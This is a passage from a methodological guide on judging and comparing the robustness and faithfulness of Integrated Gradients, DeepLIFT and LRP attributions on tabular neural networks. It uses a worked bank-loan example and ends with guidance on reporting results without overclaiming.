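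Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, ask how many datasets a study needs so that a second study of the same size, on other datasets from the same pool, would probably reach similar results. The answer depends on what must stay the same between the two studies, such as the rank of Integrated Gradients, the most robust method, or the whole order.

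In their method, the analyst runs the experiment on ten datasets, resamples the results to see how much pairs of smaller studies disagree, and extrapolates to the number of datasets at which 95% of pairs would agree closely enough. If that number is more than the analyst has used, they add ten more and repeat the calculation. Disagreement shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

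In a simulated study of 32 ways to encode categorical data, this procedure stopped at 20 datasets, with an estimated 13 needed. Identifying only the best encoders, with a looser tolerance, took about 15 datasets in a typical setting. The procedure can also be used to compare three attribution methods, but these numbers don't apply to that comparison. Matteucci and Neumann point out that the procedure's estimates concern the pool of datasets in the study. The estimates extend to other tables only if that pool represents the population, which resampling can't check.

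### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Before looking for reasons why a ranking varies, an analyst should remove each dataset in turn and recompute the ranking from the rest to see whether it depends on a single dataset.

In the invented table, LRP has the highest average score at 0.844, followed by DeepLIFT at 0.839 and Integrated Gradients at 0.824. LRP leads only because of dataset D, where it beats Integrated Gradients by 0.26. Without that dataset, LRP comes last at 0.839, behind DeepLIFT at 0.859 and Integrated Gradients at 0.853.

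Integrated Gradients has the last mean rank whichever dataset the analyst removes, but the methods' mean ranks are as close as we would expect by chance (Friedman statistic of 0.75). Removing one dataset at a time tests whether the ranking depends on any single dataset, but it can't make up for having only eight datasets.

The same procedure works for groups of tables. If three of the tables are about network traffic, removing all three together is a better test than removing one at a time, because the remaining two may contain much the same information as the one removed.

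### From "it depends" to a prediction

The claim that the ranking depends on the dataset is testable only if it includes a dataset trait that predicts which method will be more robust. Without one, any result fits the claim. The trait must be measurable without running the methods, and there should be a reason to expect it to affect the ranking.

The share of hidden units that switch between a record and its copies is a good candidate, because LRP's scores can jump at the kink where a unit switches. LRP should therefore do worse relative to Integrated Gradients as this share grows. In the invented table, the Spearman correlation between the share and LRP's lead is −0.76, slightly stronger than the 0.74 required for significance at the 0.05 level with eight datasets.

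A bank needs something more definite than a correlation, such as a cut-off. LRP beats Integrated Gradients on datasets A, B, C, D and F, where at most 6% of units switch, and loses on G and H, where at least 8% do. A cut-off of 7% correctly separates LRP's wins from its losses on every dataset except E, where LRP loses although only 3% of units switch.

The analyst chose this cut-off after seeing all eight results, so seven out of eight is an optimistic estimate of its accuracy. A fairer test leaves out one dataset, sets the cut-off from the other seven, and predicts the winner on the one left out. Doing this for each of the eight datasets also gives seven correct predictions. A baseline that ignores the trait and predicts the method that won most of the other seven datasets is right five times out of eight.

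That is encouraging but weak evidence. With five wins for LRP and three for Integrated Gradients, even an irrelevant trait would have a 1 in 7 chance of allowing a cut-off with at most one error. If the analyst had tried ten irrelevant traits, the chance that at least one did this well would be nearly 80%. Traits such as the number of features, the share of categorical columns and the accuracy of the network are all easy to compute, so it is tempting to try many. The analyst should name one or two in advance in the plan and label anything found later as exploratory.

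Grouping datasets by such traits, even without a cut-off, can show where a ranking is sensitive to the analysis as well as where it changes with the data. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* grouped its datasets by size and number of clinical variables, among other traits. The choice of how to fill in missing results and combine scores affected the ranking mainly under one performance measure, and hardly at all for the groups with many records or many clinical variables.

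If a trait explains the reversals, adding it to the variance model as a fixed effect should reduce $\sigma_D$, the variation between datasets. If $\sigma_D$ hardly changes, the trait explains little of that variation, whatever its p-value.

The decisive test is to predict the ranking on new tables. The analyst first writes down the rule, for instance that LRP is more robust than Integrated Gradients if fewer than 7% of hidden units switch and less robust otherwise. They then pick six tables that were not used to find the rule, three on each side of the cut-off, and measure the share of switching units before computing any attributions. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, and always naming the same method would get three right if the rule is correct. A wrong prediction is also useful because it shows which table to examine for another cause, as with dataset E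 here.

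## How to choose a method for one dataset and report the result

An analyst with one table and one network needs to know which of the three methods to use on that network and how far to rely on the method's attributions. They don't need a ranking that holds for other tables.

### Measuring the difference

The analyst should first check whether the methods can give different attributions. For example, if the network has a single hidden layer, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give the same attributions for the logit when they use the same baseline, so there is no need to test both.

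If the methods can differ, the analyst scores each one on the same test records and the same altered copies, then subtracts one method's score from another's for each record. Suppose the bank tests 400 applicants, and DeepLIFT's mean Spearman correlation is 0.04 higher than that of Integrated Gradients, with the differences having a standard deviation of 0.25 across applicants. To get an interval for the mean difference, the analyst draws 400 applicants with replacement from the 400, averages their differences, and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages will run from roughly 0.015 to 0.065. Three methods make three comparisons, so 98.3% intervals are safer, and here that interval would run from 0.01 to 0.07.

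Each draw should take an applicant with all 100 of their copies. Those copies are all compared with the same original attribution, so treating the 40,000 copies as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

A method can also be more robust on average but less robust for most applicants. DeepLIFT would lead by 0.04 on average if it were better by 0.58 on a tenth of the applicants and worse by 0.02 on the rest. The bank should therefore also count the applicants on whom each method is more robust.

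### Retraining with new seeds

The interval above applies only to the network tested, so a bank that retrains its network needs more evidence.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much retraining changes the attributions from four methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. On three tabular datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for a record, they counted the top features the two attributions shared. Changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, so an analyst who only reshuffles the training data will probably underestimate the effect of retraining.

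The problem also appears outside tabular data. *Signal or noise?* reports that attributions on electrocardiograms had an average correlation of only 0.52 between networks trained with different seeds.

These studies show that attributions change, but the robustness ranking of the methods may not. To find out, the bank can train ten networks and repeat the comparison on each. Suppose DeepLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.04, 0.05, 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.02, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03. The average is 0.025, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.043, so DeepLIFT is more robust on average for networks trained this way. But the standard deviation is also 0.025, and the lead on the next network could plausibly be from −0.035 to 0.085, so the bank should rerun the comparison whenever it retrains.

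If the baselines are drawn at random, the analyst needs a second seed for them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources of variation by changing one seed while keeping the other fixed. It found that retraining generally caused more disagreement between SHAP explanations on small tables, such as German Credit, while SHAP's own sampling caused more on two larger tables.

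### Varying the perturbation

The analyst should choose a main step size that matches the errors they care about, because the default of 0.05 is not based on the bank's data. If applicants round their income to the nearest €1,000, the error is at most €500, or 0.04 standard deviations. A typing error in the debt column could be much larger. The analyst should then repeat the comparison at half and double the main step size.

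The analyst should also record how much the logit changes across the copies. Kiourti and colleagues object that the usual robustness measures largely ignore this change. If a method looks unstable mainly on copies where the logit changes a lot, it may be describing the network correctly.

If DeepLIFT is the most robust method at every step size, the bank doesn't need to worry about which step size it chooses. If the ranking reverses at some step sizes, the bank should use the result for the step size that matches the errors in its own data, and report the reversal.

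### Checking faithfulness

One faithfulness test resets random groups of features to reference values and compares the sum of their attribution scores with the fall in the logit. Suppose debt and housing score 0.9 and 0.1, and resetting both lowers an applicant's default logit from 1.2 to 0.3. The scores add up to 1.0 and the logit falls by 0.9, so the gap is 0.1. Infidelity is the average squared gap over many groups, and faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the summed scores and the falls in the logit.

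Infidelity penalises LRP when its scores add up to more than the change in the output, even if their proportions are right. Faithfulness correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so it is a fairer test of LRP. The choice of reference value can favour some methods, so the analyst should repeat the test with several reference values, such as zero and the values of randomly chosen borrowers.

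The bank should set a minimum level of faithfulness in advance, drop any method below it, and choose among the rest by robustness.

### Why robustness can't settle the choice

Two networks can have equally robust attributions that are identical for an applicant, although the applicant would need opposite advice. Let $x$ be the applicant's standardised debt, with a zero baseline, and compare

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

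$f$ and $g$ both equal 1 at $x=2$ and 0 at the baseline, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give debt a score of 1 in both networks. If debt changes by 0.05, the score changes by 0.05 in both. But slightly reducing debt lowers the default logit under $f$ and raises it under $g$.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers the broad class of methods that are complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. It shows that for any score and any behaviour of the model near the input, a piecewise linear function exists that has both. ReLU networks can represent such functions, so without further assumptions about the network, using the score alone to predict what happens when the feature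 changes is no better than random guessing.

LRP usually isn't complete on networks with biases, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With a negligible $\epsilon$, it gives 2 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, which correctly shows the effect of a small change. It can still mislead about a large change. Under $g$, reducing debt from 2 to 0 lowers the logit from 1 to 0, although LRP's negative score suggests that debt lowers the logit.

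The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications. For 20 test records per dataset, they shifted each numerical feature by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attribution could predict which way the output moved, and whether the output moved much at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but not reliably. The experiments didn't include DeepLIFT or LRP.

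This failure probably comes partly from how the researchers read the scores. They took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. With a zero baseline, that is wrong even for a linear model, because a below-average value with a positive weight gets a negative score. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids the problem because no value can lie below the minimum, and this version of Integrated Gradients generally did better. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would also help, but wouldn't remove the ambiguity between $f$ and $g$.

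Robustness can conflict with useful advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both change continuously with the input and always point towards a change that gets the person a better decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose value on some feature is at most −1 or at least 1, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. An applicant at −0.1 can only be approved by lowering the value, and one at 0.1 only by raising it. An attribution that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, and there it gives no direction to an applicant who could still be approved.

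To tell an applicant whether less debt would help, the bank needs to query the network itself by entering a lower debt and reading the new prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries like this once the question is precise. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether small changes to ten features affect the output of a model whose slope is at most 1.

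### Combining the three methods

The bank doesn't have to choose one method. Vascotto and colleagues merge the feature orders of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP into a combined explanation. With $r_{lj}$ for the rank that method $l$ gives feature $j$ by absolute score, where 1 is the most important, the combined value is

$$c_j=\frac{\sum_l r_{lj}\,w_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,(1+0.15\,n_j),\qquad w_{lj}=\frac{\sigma(a_l)}{\sqrt{|\bar a_l|\cdot|a_{lj}|}}$$

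Here $a_l$ is the method's attribution, $\bar a_l$ its average score and $\sigma(a_l)$ its standard deviation. The feature with the lowest $c_j$ ranks first. A score close to zero gets a large weight, so a single method that gives a feature such a score can lower its rank. The number of methods that disagree on the sign of the score is $n_j$, and each one raises $c_j$ by 15%, which also lowers the feature's rank.

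The table applies the formula to invented scores for the loan applicant. Ranks are in brackets.

| Feature | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP | Weighted rank | After the sign penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.30 (3) | −0.45 (2) | 0.50 (2) | 2.40 | 2.76 |
| Debt | 0.90 (1) | 1.05 (1) | 1.20 (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years in job | 0.40 (2) | 0.40 (3) | 0.40 (3) | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Housing | 0.10 (4) | 0.10 (4) | 0.10 (4) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

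The three weights for income are 1.53, 1.54 and 0.77. They give it a weighted rank of 2.40, which puts it second. LRP gives income the opposite sign from the other two methods, so the penalty raises its weighted rank to 2.76 and income drops behind years in the job.

The other way to merge the three methods is to average their attributions. The positive and negative scores for income would then largely cancel, leaving −0.10, close in magnitude to housing's 0.08. Vascotto and colleagues designed their formula partly to avoid this kind of cancellation.

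The formula as printed gives LRP almost no influence when the output is close to its baseline value, because $\bar a_l$ is then close to zero for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and both methods get very large weights. A score of exactly zero makes the weight infinite. Anyone implementing the formula has to decide how to handle these cases.

Next, the analyst compares the combined order's robustness score with those of similar validation records. Suppose the applicant scores 0.88, and the seven nearest validation records score 0.91, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.58, an average of 0.76. With a threshold of 0.80, the applicant's explanation is uncertain because its own score passes but the average for similar records does not, which suggests an unstable region. An explanation whose own score is below 0.80 counts as non-robust.

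### What combining can and can't improve

Vascotto and colleagues state that, in their approach, a combined explanation can't be more robust than its best component. A bank that only wants the highest robustness score should therefore use the best single method. Vascotto and colleagues present the combination as a cautious choice that flags records as doubtful when a method is unstable or the methods disagree.

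They illustrate the property with results but don't prove it, and it doesn't hold for every average of ranks. Suppose all three methods rank four features in the same order, but on an altered copy each swaps a different pair of adjacent features. Each method's Spearman correlation is then 0.8. With equal weights, the average ranks are 1.33, 2, 3 and 3.67, so the combined order hasn't changed and its correlation is 1.

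Experiments on images also contradict a general version of the property. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) combined seven methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but not LRP, on five networks. For each image, they chose the weights that minimised how much the combined attribution changed on average under small perturbations. This combination changed less than every component on all five networks. On one of them, MobileNetV2, the unweighted average also changed less than every component, with a change of 0.586 against 0.747 for the best single method.

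More robustness didn't always bring more faithfulness. In a second experiment, with a different set of methods, the combination optimised for robustness had an infidelity of 2.68 on the network DenseNet121, compared with 2.60 for SmoothGrad alone (lower is better). Decker and colleagues recommend optimising for both robustness and faithfulness.

A bank can also average several retrained networks. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that for Integrated Gradients, explaining the averaged network gives exactly the same result as averaging the attributions of the individual networks. The averaged attribution depends less on any one seed, but it is the right explanation only if the bank uses the averaged network to make its decisions.

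### How well the check worked

Nobody knows the true robustness of an explanation, so Vascotto and colleagues tested their robustness scores indirectly, by measuring how often their three networks disagreed about a record's class. On HELOC, the networks disagreed on 43.6% of the non-robust records and 17.8% of the robust ones. On the dry beans data, they disagreed on 4.4% of the non-robust records and 4.7% of the robust ones.

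The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises this test over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random record on which the networks agree has a higher robustness score than a random record on which they disagree. An uninformative score would have an AUC of 0.5. The table gives AUCs averaged over the three networks, and disagreement rates for the combined explanation with medoid-based copies. In the table, "robust" means only that a record's own score is at least 0.80, without the check on its neighbours.

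| Dataset | Disagreement, robust (%) | Disagreement, non-robust (%) | AUC, combined, medoid | AUC, combined, random | AUC, averaged, medoid | AUC, averaged, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.571 | 0.484 | 0.485 | 0.407 |
| Cancer | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.735 | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.661 |
| White wine | 5.9 | 7.6 | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.593 | 0.661 |
| Adult | 6.2 | 19.3 | 0.702 | 0.828 | 0.670 | 0.808 |
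| Bank | 4.0 | 9.8 | 0.667 | 0.661 | 0.388 | 0.470 |
| HELOC | 17.8 | 43.6 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.667 | 0.588 |
| Ocean | 14.8 | 19.7 | 0.519 | 0.435 | 0.513 | 0.405 |

The mushroom dataset is missing because its three networks never disagreed.

The combined explanation with medoid-based copies is clearly informative on Adult, bank and HELOC, but close to random guessing on white wine and ocean. Nine of the 28 AUCs are below 0.5, which means disagreement was more common among records with higher robustness scores. Chance can't explain this on ocean, where the networks disagreed on about 1,550 of 10,000 records.

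Even on HELOC, a robust explanation is weak reassurance. The networks disagreed on 125 records, and 64 of these had passed the robustness threshold, because more records are robust than non-robust.

The test also can't show whether the attributions are right. Records near the decision boundary are likely to have unstable attributions and networks that disagree. The predicted probability might identify those records as well as the test does, but Vascotto and colleagues don't report that comparison. A bank could make the comparison on its own data before computing thousands of extra attributions.

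### Reporting the result

Readers can judge or repeat a comparison only if the report lists everything that could have changed the outcome. The table shows what the bank might write.

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Loan table, 400 test applicants, correlated columns kept |
| Networks | Two hidden ReLU layers, ten sets of starting weights |
| Explained output | Logit of the predicted class |
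| Methods | Zero baseline; 200 steps for Integrated Gradients; Rescale for DeepLIFT; epsilon rule with biases kept for LRP; library versions |
| Altered copies | 100 per applicant, medoid-based, step of 0.05, 96% kept their class |
| Measure | Mean Spearman correlation of absolute scores, one score per original feature |
| Result | DeepLIFT ahead of Integrated Gradients by 0.04 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.065) on the network in use, and ahead on eight of ten retrained networks |
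| Other checks | Results at half and double the step; faithfulness of each method |

The conclusion should claim no more than these details support. Three common kinds of sentence claim too much.

Vascotto and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients had a lower average Spearman correlation than DeepLIFT and LRP with the gamma rule on 1,000 test records from Adult, explained on one ReLU network with medoid-based copies. This evidence does not support the broader claim that Integrated Gradients is the least robust method on tabular data.

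A report can state that, on HELOC, three networks disagreed less often about records with robust combined explanations (17.8%) than about the others (43.6%), and that there was hardly any difference on beans. These results don't support the broader claim that a prediction can be trusted if its explanation is robust.

A feature can receive an attribution score because the network uses it, even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a bank's network predicts default from an income column that includes one-off bonuses and a second column that lists those bonuses. If only regular pay is related to default, a good network will subtract the bonus from income, so the bonus gets a score although it has no statistical link to default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that give them importance.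 The bank can write: "For this applicant, the network's default logit depends on the bonus column. This doesn't show that bonuses are related to default."
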